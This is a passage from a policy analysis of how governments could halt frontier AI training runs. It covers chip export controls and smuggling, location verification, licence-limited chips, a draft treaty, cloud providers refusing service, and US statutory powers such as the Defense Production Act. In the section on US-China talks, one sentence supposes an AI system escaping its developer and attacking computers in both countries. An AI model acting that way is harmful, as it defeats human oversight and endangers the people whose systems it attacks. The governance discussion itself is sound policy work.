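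This policy did not cover Blackwell chips. Even so, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories were likely to make that year. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so a million would equal more than half of OpenAI's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025.

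The bureau tightened other parts of the system on 19 November through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Sellers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The bureau also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose favourable treatment under the export rules.

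The new rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs made abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has approved status or the factory can rebut the presumption. The bureau has now removed some ways to rebut it.

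The government can make such changes quickly because the 2018 Act exempts them from the usual advance notice and public comment. Both rules took effect the day they were published. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not make these decisions alone. It stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. A president who wanted to trade chip sales for something from China could loosen the controls as quickly as the government tightened them.

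### Smuggling and enforcement

Large numbers of chips have reached China despite the controls. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The New Carlisle data centre, by comparison, has about 1.1 gigawatts. The estimate is rough because smugglers hide their shipments, but even half the estimated amount would be enough for a frontier training run if one company could gather the chips in one place.

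A licence does not solve the problem, because the bureau can do little to check what happens to the chips after delivery. Tang and Tran point out that a Chinese buyer can pass chips on, hide the real user behind a shell company, or use the same machines for civilian and military work. American enforcement also has difficulties. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips to find out whether officials mishandled it.

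The controls still seem to have made chips scarcer in China. Chinese companies rented computing power abroad and pressed for permission to import H200s. They would have had less reason to do either if smugglers could supply all the chips they wanted.

### Why it cannot stop an American training run

Export controls apply only when a chip or related technology goes to a foreign place or person. The commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies as covering all destinations outside the United States. Anthropic exports nothing when it trains a model in Indiana on chips already there, so it could continue even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused every pending license application.

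A complete ban on exports might even help American developers, because Nvidia would have more chips to sell them. The January rule already puts American customers first. The November rule exempts companies with American headquarters from the licence requirement in the five high-risk countries if the seller reports the shipments.

The bureau has some influence over American companies that want to build data centres abroad, since it could refuse to license chips for a new site in a country where exporting them requires a licence. But those companies could build in the United States instead. To stop a training run there, the government would need a different law, such as an emergency power over domestic industry.

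### Chips are not used up

A reactor operator has to keep buying licensed fuel, but an AI developer needs no licence to own a chip in the United States, and a chip that works this year will usually work next year. Cutting off the supply of new chips would therefore slow the industry's growth without reducing its present capacity.

OpenAI could clearly train several more frontier models with the chips it already has. At the end of 2025, the half of its computing power that went to research was equivalent to about 850,000 H100s. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, those chips could complete about 5×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, ten times the largest known training run. OpenAI would struggle to use them all for one model because they are in different places.

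The same chips would also become more useful as methods improved. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective, developers gain the equivalent of fifteen times as much compute each year. Without new chips, once developers had put their spare capacity to use, they might still gain a factor of three a year from better methods. Progress in methods would not stop, but it would probably slow, since researchers need chips to test ideas.

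Like a halt in licensing, a halt in supply would favour the leading developers, because newcomers would not yet have bought their chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let an authority check whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that no other machine has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

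Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, though Tang and Tran report that it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Early demonstrations by various developers located chips to within a few hundred miles. That precision could reveal a move from Brazil to China, but could not reliably distinguish Singapore from the neighbouring part of Malaysia. Tang and Tran's expert group saw such checks as a way to decide which chips to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

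Under a moratorium, location checks could help inspectors find chips outside declared sites, but they would not show whether a chip in a declared data centre was running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Nvidia stresses that its software cannot switch a chip off.

### Limiting what a chip can do

Some engineers want chips that track their own usage and stop at a limit. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block has a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless the owner gets a new licence. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate processor inside a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

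If a chip needed a licence that runs out, it would be much more like reactor fuel. Officials could impose a halt by not renewing licences, and installed chips would gradually stop running. This would work in the United States and in private data centres, although Congress would probably have to make the licences compulsory.

No working prototype of such a system exists. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, secure counters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the feature unless someone could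 add it later.

A determined government could probably defeat any lock, given enough time with the chip. Ansari therefore recommends the standard that international nuclear inspectors use, under which a seal can be breakable as long as breaking it leaves a trace. This is enough only if someone inspects the seal and can respond if it has been broken.

Inspectors can also look for signs of AI training from outside the chip, such as electricity use and network traffic. In tests with cooperative operators, software using such signs identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Electricity meters alone can reveal a large cluster but cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

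### The Compute Pause Button

The 2025 paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, combines these ideas in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", intended to let governments prevent any training run above a set amount of computation. Some of its ten mechanisms are physical limits, such as caps on a chip's total operations, licences that a chip can check offline, and restrictions on how many chips can work together. Others would trace chips from factory to user or limit how many chips companies can make and export.

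The paper compares the system to income tax. Legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Similarly, governments would set a limit on computing, chips and suppliers would block most breaches in advance, and inspectors would look for the rest.

Its weakest point is the limit, which, like any compute threshold, would have to fall as methods improved. The paper suggests that experts lower it when a new model matches an older one with less computation. But they would know this only after someone had trained the more efficient model, so the limit would always lag behind progress. The paper also concedes that some mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

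### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and inspectors would check the chips in person. The agreement does not rely on new hardware.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the largest known run. The limit is 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The developer would have to show inspectors its training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.

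Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these chips, move them where necessary and submit a register, which they would update every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. The 16-chip threshold is consistent with the limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

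Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, although it would be easier, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, even if those are a small share of the world's total. They also reject voluntary registration, because each country would suspect the others of hiding chips.

Much of this has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not counted as a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts inspections under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for inspecting its chip factories.

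Besides controlling chips, the draft bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect, because better methods could make its limits ineffective. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after two years 16 H100s could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP run in about 80 days instead of two years. To enforce the ban, coalition members would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Research would be much harder to police than a data centre, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper.

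Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was ready to sign such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages. Some of the tools the agreement would need exist, but governments have never combined them for this purpose.

| Measure | Built or tested so far | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | In force since 2022 | Where chips go after delivery |
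| Location checks | Nvidia has software for Blackwell chips | Precision, and resistance to tampering |
| Recognising training from outside the chip | 95% accuracy in cooperative tests | Whether operators could disguise their work |
| Counting a chip's operations | Basic counters on the H100 | Whether a dishonest owner could alter them |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Designs only | Whether they work, and when they could become common |
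| Inspectors in data centres | Long experience in nuclear and chemical plants | Whether rival countries would admit them |

### Developers in other countries

An American moratorium would not bind a developer in China. Export controls on chips could not make that developer stop either, but they can make catching up harder. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chip controls could lengthen that period and so make a domestic pause easier to defend.

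SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond to the November rule by training at home and using foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. This would reduce the number of American-designed chips they could use for training, but it would also move the training to where the US government could not monitor it.

Chinese developers can also spread their work by publishing a model's weights. DeepSeek trained its open-weight R1 model with about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. By the first calculation above, about 1,300 H100s could do that in 90 days. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on far fewer chips, and nobody can recall the published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could not prevent people from using such models. It would limit only how much further training people could do.

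Europe, the Gulf states and other places with enough money pose a smaller version of the same problem. Most of them buy American-designed chips, so the US government could refuse to supply a developer that ignored a pause. That would be hard to justify if American companies were still training.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis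 communications.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

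None of these announcements limited training runs or provided for chip counts or inspections. A channel for incidents could help if an AI system escaped from its developer and attacked computers in both countries, but it would not help either government find out whether the other was training a more powerful model. The United States published its new chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, so the two countries were still competing over chips.

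The talks at least give officials a place to discuss limits. Past arms control agreements often began with communication and exchanges of information, and the staged version of the draft treaty would start the same way. But an agreement on training would be worth little until each side could check the other's data centres.

### Surveillance and rival supply

Tracking chips requires tracking their owners. Inspecting a data centre with 100,000 chips would be comparable to inspecting a reactor, and the public would lose little privacy. A limit of 16 H100s would also affect universities and small companies. If training methods kept improving, regulators would have to lower the limit until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

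They admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor training and researchers, but reply that a race to superintelligence could put even greater power in the hands of a few people. That argument depends on superintelligence being close and on the treaty being able to prevent it. Someone who doubts either has good reason to object to the surveillance. Inspectors could also pass a company's code to their own government, and the United States and China would each have reason to suspect the other of doing so.

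Controls also encourage other countries to make their own chips. Tang and Tran argue that each new condition on American chips may shorten China's dependence on them. Relaxing the controls has not ended China's efforts either. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Chinese officials approved imports selectively, reportedly requiring some buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. China could train better models on the H200s while building factories to make its own chips.

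If American officials could switch off a chip, foreign buyers would have a stronger reason to buy from other suppliers. The best chance of avoiding this is for several countries to control the licences together, as in the draft treaty, where neither the United States nor China could act alone. But a shared system takes longer to negotiate, and the concentration of chipmaking that makes it possible may not last. Ansari warns that the secure hardware may take about as long to develop and deploy as that concentration lasts.

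### Chip control under the six tests

| Test | US export control | Monitored chips under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The Commerce Department, under direction from the White House | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What it withholds | New chips, and some remote use of chips abroad | Permission to use large groups of chips for training |
| Whom it reaches | Foreign buyers and the companies that supply them | Every developer in a member country, including at home |
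| What happens if nobody acts | Restricted buyers get no new chips; American developers continue | Runs above 10²² FLOP do not start |
| How breaches come to light | Sales records, investigations and tips; location checks for some chips | Registers, inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
| What a breach costs | Up to 20 years in prison, twice the value of the sale, and loss of export rights | Sanctions, and in the last resort action to disrupt the project |

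## Refusal of cloud service

The owners of chips already in the United States could often stop a company from training on them, which export controls cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and a cloud company can cut a customer off by revoking its account.

### Where developers get their computing power

A developer can rent chips in someone else's data centre, lease a site that a partner runs for it, or build its own. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimum payments even if it leaves the chips idle (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). An amended share prospectus put the minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Google and Microsoft contracts run until 2033 and Amazon's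 until 2036. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor.

Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing leases for sites of its own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. One aim is to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors.

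OpenAI has also spread its business across several providers. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and that year OpenAI signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly train on machines they own, though Meta also rents some. An independent provider's refusal could therefore seriously disrupt two of the five leading developers.

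### Record keeper, verifier and enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what cloud companies could do for a regulator. It compares these companies to banks, which keep records of their customers, check who they are, ask about suspicious payments and sometimes block them. It also calls for cloud companies to protect models from theft, but record keeping, checking and blocking matter more for a moratorium.

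A cloud company keeps records of who rented which machines and for how long. It would usually hand these over only in response to a warrant or another legal demand, although a law could require it to report very large training runs without being asked. The records would help investigators trace a dangerous model back to its developer.

As a verifier, a cloud company checks what its customers say. Suppose a law restricts large training runs, and a developer declares that it is training several small models. The company compares the declaration with how its machines are behaving. If the two do not match, it asks for an explanation, and if the explanation is poor, it refers the case to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

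A cloud company could enforce a moratorium by withholding computing power. It could close an account, reduce the number of machines available or switch off a particular job. It could also refuse to provide enough chips for a run above a compute threshold until the developer proved that it had government approval. Only this last measure would stop a run by default, since the others would require somebody to notice the run first.

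### What a provider can see

A cloud company knows from billing records alone how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify this. Multiplying the chips' combined top speed by the rental time gives the most computation the customer could have done. A customer that rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days could have done at most about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, so it cannot have crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ on those machines. A customer that rented 32,000 for the same period could have reached 5×10²⁶, though it might instead have trained several smaller models or run models for the public.

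To tell a large training run from a chatbot service, the provider can look at technical data that it often already collects to keep its machines working. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas a chatbot service has to exchange data with its users all day.

Heim and colleagues propose a procedure for using these signs. A provider would first list the few hardware configurations it offers that can handle frontier training. It would run or simulate different jobs on them, record the data, and use it to set thresholds or train software to recognise each type of job. It would then verify the identity of every customer using that hardware, ask what they were using it for, and check the answer automatically. Staff would investigate doubtful cases.

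The evidence that the software would work is encouraging but limited. In one experiment, it was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, a somewhat different task from spotting a frontier training run. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. A 5% error rate could also be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, software at that error rate would flag nine or ten of the runs and about fifty harmless jobs.

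A developer could also disguise its work, for example by making the chips communicate in unusual patterns. This would probably make training slower and more expensive, but a company that expected to gain billions from a forbidden model might accept that. The developer could not easily hide how many chips it used, because the cloud provider bills for them.

A cloud company normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so it cannot tell which model is running, what the developer trained it on, or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. It could not have checked Anthropic's 14-day wait, since the same chips could be running an older model. Engineers may eventually build secure hardware that lets a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues thought this needed further research.

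### Laws aimed at foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records of them, and report any who trained highly capable models. The rule was meant to carry out part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but the department had not finished it when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The identity checks still had some legal basis, because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in 2021. But in February 2026 Tang and Tran still described cloud services as having no dedicated system of controls.

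Export law had left the same gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent time on an advanced chip that it could not buy.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would close the gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It would let the Commerce Department control the use of a chip "by a foreign person" over a network from a different location, if the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a version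 the month before. The House bill then went to the Senate banking committee, where it remained in June. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

The bureau's November 2026 rule already closes part of the gap by controlling the chips that a data centre abroad buys. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points on the bureau's performance score, which is about 760 H100s. A data centre cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule followed suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed was selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to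 AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors introduced it in June, and one said the aim was to stop foreign adversaries from renting technology they cannot buy (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

All these measures were aimed at foreign customers, and none would require Amazon to refuse Anthropic the use of chips in Indiana. Heim and colleagues recommended extending record keeping to American customers at the frontier, and adding verification and enforcement later. The identity checks would be simple, because Amazon already knows who Anthropic is. A duty to refuse service would be a much larger change, and neither the 2024 proposal nor the Remote Access Security Act contains one for domestic training.

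### Universities and cloud companies compared

The NIH also relied on universities as intermediaries to police compliance with its Guidelines. A cloud company would be well placed to do similar checks, and its meters would provide better evidence of customers' computer use than a university committee had of laboratory work.

But whereas a university risked its NIH funding by tolerating a breach, a cloud company risks income by reporting or refusing a developer, because the developer is its customer. Anthropic's minimum payments do not remove this risk, because Anthropic owes them only as providers deliver the capacity. If Amazon withheld capacity without legal justification, it could also breach the contract and give Anthropic grounds to end it. A law would have to make the penalty for serving a forbidden run larger than the revenue from it.

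Some cloud companies also invest in AI developers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon about $5 billion under one signed in April. Amazon's holding was already so close to its 12% limit that some older loans could not convert into shares. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, a 12% stake would have been worth about $116 billion. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in instalments that depend on reaching targets for computing capacity. A long halt would threaten the value of the shares and the growth Amazon is paying for.

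A provider's other interests could make it too willing to refuse service. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they might put their own need for chips first. SpaceXAI could train Grok on any capacity it took back from Anthropic. A university had less to gain from closing one of its own laboratories. If providers could decide which runs were dangerous, a developer would have good reason to suspect their motives, so a public body should decide.

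### Who would have to refuse whom

If the US government wanted to stop Anthropic's next training run and had the legal power to order cloud companies to refuse to host it, officials would first have to find out where the run was taking place. If it was at Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Amazon could revoke Anthropic's access to the machines within minutes. Preferably, it would cut off only the machines used for training, so that Claude stayed available to customers.

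Refusing service might only delay the training run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so Anthropic could resume from the latest copy if it could retrieve it. Its software can already divide work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Moving a half-finished run to a different type of chip would probably take considerable engineering, and Anthropic would need enough connected chips at the new site, perhaps diverted from serving its paying customers, but it would have a strong incentive to try.

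The order would therefore have to cover Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI as well as Amazon, and eventually the partners that manage Anthropic's leased sites. Without an order, these competitors could violate the Sherman Act by agreeing to boycott a customer. SpaceXAI's contracts let it withdraw on its own from early 2027, but only with 90 days' notice, and many training runs could finish in that time.

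| Developer to be stopped | Who would have to refuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the managers of its leased sites | Several are investors, competitors or both |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and any other large supplier | A run could move to whichever supplier the order missed |
| Google DeepMind | Google | The supplier and the developer are the same company |
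| Meta | Meta, and the companies it rents from | Meta could train on its own machines |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | The supplier and the developer are the same company |

The limit of this method is clearest at Google, which trains its models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of computing power internal. A law could make Google's data centre division keep the same records on Google DeepMind as on any customer, which would help an inspector. But if the law required the division to refuse service, the division would still answer to the chief executive who wanted the model. The government would in effect be ordering Google itself to stop, and regulating the division would add only the records.

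### Privacy, foreign providers and private data centres

Customers trust cloud companies with medical records, trade secrets and private messages, and may not want those companies monitoring them for forbidden work. Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can ignore nearly all customers, because very few rent enough chips for frontier training. They propose using data about how the machines behave, without looking at what customers have stored on them.

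This reply is less convincing if developers can split their work across clusters. Some of the experts whom Tang and Tran consulted warned that if a developer could divide a job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across many accounts, including those of university researchers and start-ups. Others thought the threshold could stay high, since ordinary research uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier run. They are probably right for now. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in the same place, which makes scattered rentals a poor substitute for a single cluster. But the problem would grow as better methods reduced the number of chips needed.

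Developers worry more specifically about confidentiality. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers can learn about its business and computing needs. Closer monitoring would let Google and Microsoft learn even more about a competitor's plans, unless an independent body held the data.

A strict American rule might also push developers towards foreign providers, or towards American providers' data centres abroad. Heim and colleagues therefore want other countries to adopt similar rules. Until they do, the United States could attach conditions to chip sales to foreign data centres. Tang and Tran's group considered limits on access "quite doable" for those data centres, because officials can write them into the export licence, but found the law more complicated for data centres in the United States. A frontier developer would also struggle to find tens of thousands of spare chips abroad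 at short notice.

A developer can escape a provider's refusal more reliably by owning its data centre. Tang and Tran note that owning hardware can be cheaper than renting it and less exposed to policy changes, so each new condition on renting gives developers another reason to buy. Anthropic expects its leased sites to provide a growing share of its computing power. For now, the partners that run those sites could still refuse to operate them, and the government could order the partners to stop. If Anthropic later took over the buildings and staff as well, it would no longer depend on an outside provider that could refuse.

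### Cloud refusal under the six tests

| Test | Cloud companies now | Cloud companies with a legal duty to refuse unapproved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other data centre owners | A government, acting through the same companies |
| What it withholds | Rented computing power | Rented computing power for runs above a threshold |
| Whom it reaches | Developers that rent, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic among the leaders | The same developers; Google, Meta and SpaceXAI only if the duty covers internal use |
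| What happens if nobody acts | Training continues | A large run on rented chips does not start |
| How breaches come to light | Billing records, if anyone has a reason to look | Billing records, technical data and checks on customers' declarations |
| What a breach costs | Perhaps the developer's account, if it broke the provider's own terms | The developer's access to rented chips, and a penalty for the provider that lawmakers would have to set |

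## Existing legal powers that could reach a training run

No cloud provider can refuse service to a developer that owns its chips, so only a government could make it stop. Suppose an American company began a 90-day training run on 5 November 2026, using its own chips and money. On 5 December, day 30, federal officials conclude that nobody can show the finished model will be safe, but they also cannot show that it will be dangerous. They have 60 days to act before the run ends on 3 February 2027.

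President Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, Roll Call reported. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded, however, that existing law could not support a full AI licensing system, although several statutes could supply parts of one. Interrupting a single training run is a smaller task than licensing, but officials would still need a statute that authorizes it.

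### The steel seizure case

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike. Truman thought a steel shortage would endanger soldiers, and he relied on his constitutional powers because no statute clearly allowed the seizure. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure.

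Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures and decided against it.

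A president could not justify an order to stop training by the danger alone. Congress has never voted on whether presidents may halt a training run, which might put the order in Jackson's middle category, where the president's authority is uncertain. But Congress once gave presidents the power to requisition property and let it lapse after the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. If a president seized the company's data centre, the company would argue that Congress had withdrawn the power to do so.

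Even an unlawful order could delay the company's training run. A district judge ruled against Truman on 29 April, but higher courts let the government keep the steel mills until the Supreme Court decided the case, 55 days after the seizure. On that timetable, a data centre seized on day 30 would return to its owner on day 85. Courts can move faster, as when Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's main measures against Anthropic after 27 days. At that speed, the data centre's owner would resume training from its last saved copy about four weeks late.

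### Demanding information under the Defense Production Act

Officials would probably try the Defense Production Act of 1950 first. It gives the president powers over industry for "national defense". According to the definition quoted in National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, that term now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that could attack power grids might well fall within that definition.

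President Biden used the Act in October 2023 to make developers report on their largest models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explained that they had to disclose their training, cybersecurity and safety test results. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the largest known run. Ansari notes that the order also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Companies were reporting by late January 2024. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

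Trump cancelled the order without changing the statute behind it. Section 705 of the Act still lets the government subpoena records, take testimony and inspect a company's premises. On day 30, officials could demand to know how large the run was, how the company was protecting the weights and what its tests had found. If the company answered within two or three weeks, officials would have this information by about day 50, but training would still be under way.

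Lawyers disagree about how much section 705 allows. The Hill's opinion article *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* called Biden's order an abuse of a law meant to prevent wartime shortages. The Institute for Law & AI found the main public objections legally dubious but accepted that the order was unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush warned that using it in peacetime would intrude on private business.

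Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered a more demanding use, in which the government would require companies to submit models for testing before release. They thought the Act did not support this, because Congress meant the information power to help officials find weak points in supply chains. A demand for facts about a run is closer to what the text allows, so a court could accept it and still reject a demand for the model itself.

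### Filling the chips with other work

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its contracts before others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used it to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's schedule. The Act also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, though the Institute for Law & AI found that no president had done so since the end of the Cold War.

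In principle, officials could use a priority order to buy so much computing time for defence work that the company had no chips left to train its model. If the company had 100,000 H100s and the government paid $2 an hour for each, renting all of them for 60 days would cost about $290 million. That is far less than the price of the chips, and a small sum for the Pentagon.

The company would have good grounds to object. Under the regulations, a supplier can reject a priority order for a service it does not provide, and a developer that uses all its chips itself does not sell computing time. SpaceXAI would find this harder to argue because it rents capacity to Anthropic. A judge would also ask whether the military needed the computing time or only wanted to keep the company from using it. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president must find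 that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

LawAI's survey also considers a more direct order, which would tell a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, but calls it unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 came closest, but it was meant to make the company provide a service. Some experts cited in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* thought that even carrying out that threat would have been unprecedented.

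Presidents have almost always used the Defense Production Act to increase supply. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. No clause limits the Act to increasing production, but a court would notice that nobody had used it to prevent production.

Wilfully disobeying a priority order or a demand for information carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would not matter to a company of this size, but an executive might be unwilling to risk prison.

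### An agreement that antitrust law would allow

Section 708 of the Act could help a company that is willing to stop but afraid of its competitors. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use it to pause, or to agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Section 708 might therefore protect the kind of slowdown that subscribers sued over in September.

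An agreement under section 708 requires the president to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, officials to supervise the meetings, and the attorney general to approve the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement took effect in August, about three months after a public meeting on the draft. At the same speed, an agreement begun on day 30 would be ready around day 120, a month after the run ended. Officials could prepare one before the next run, but no company would have to join.

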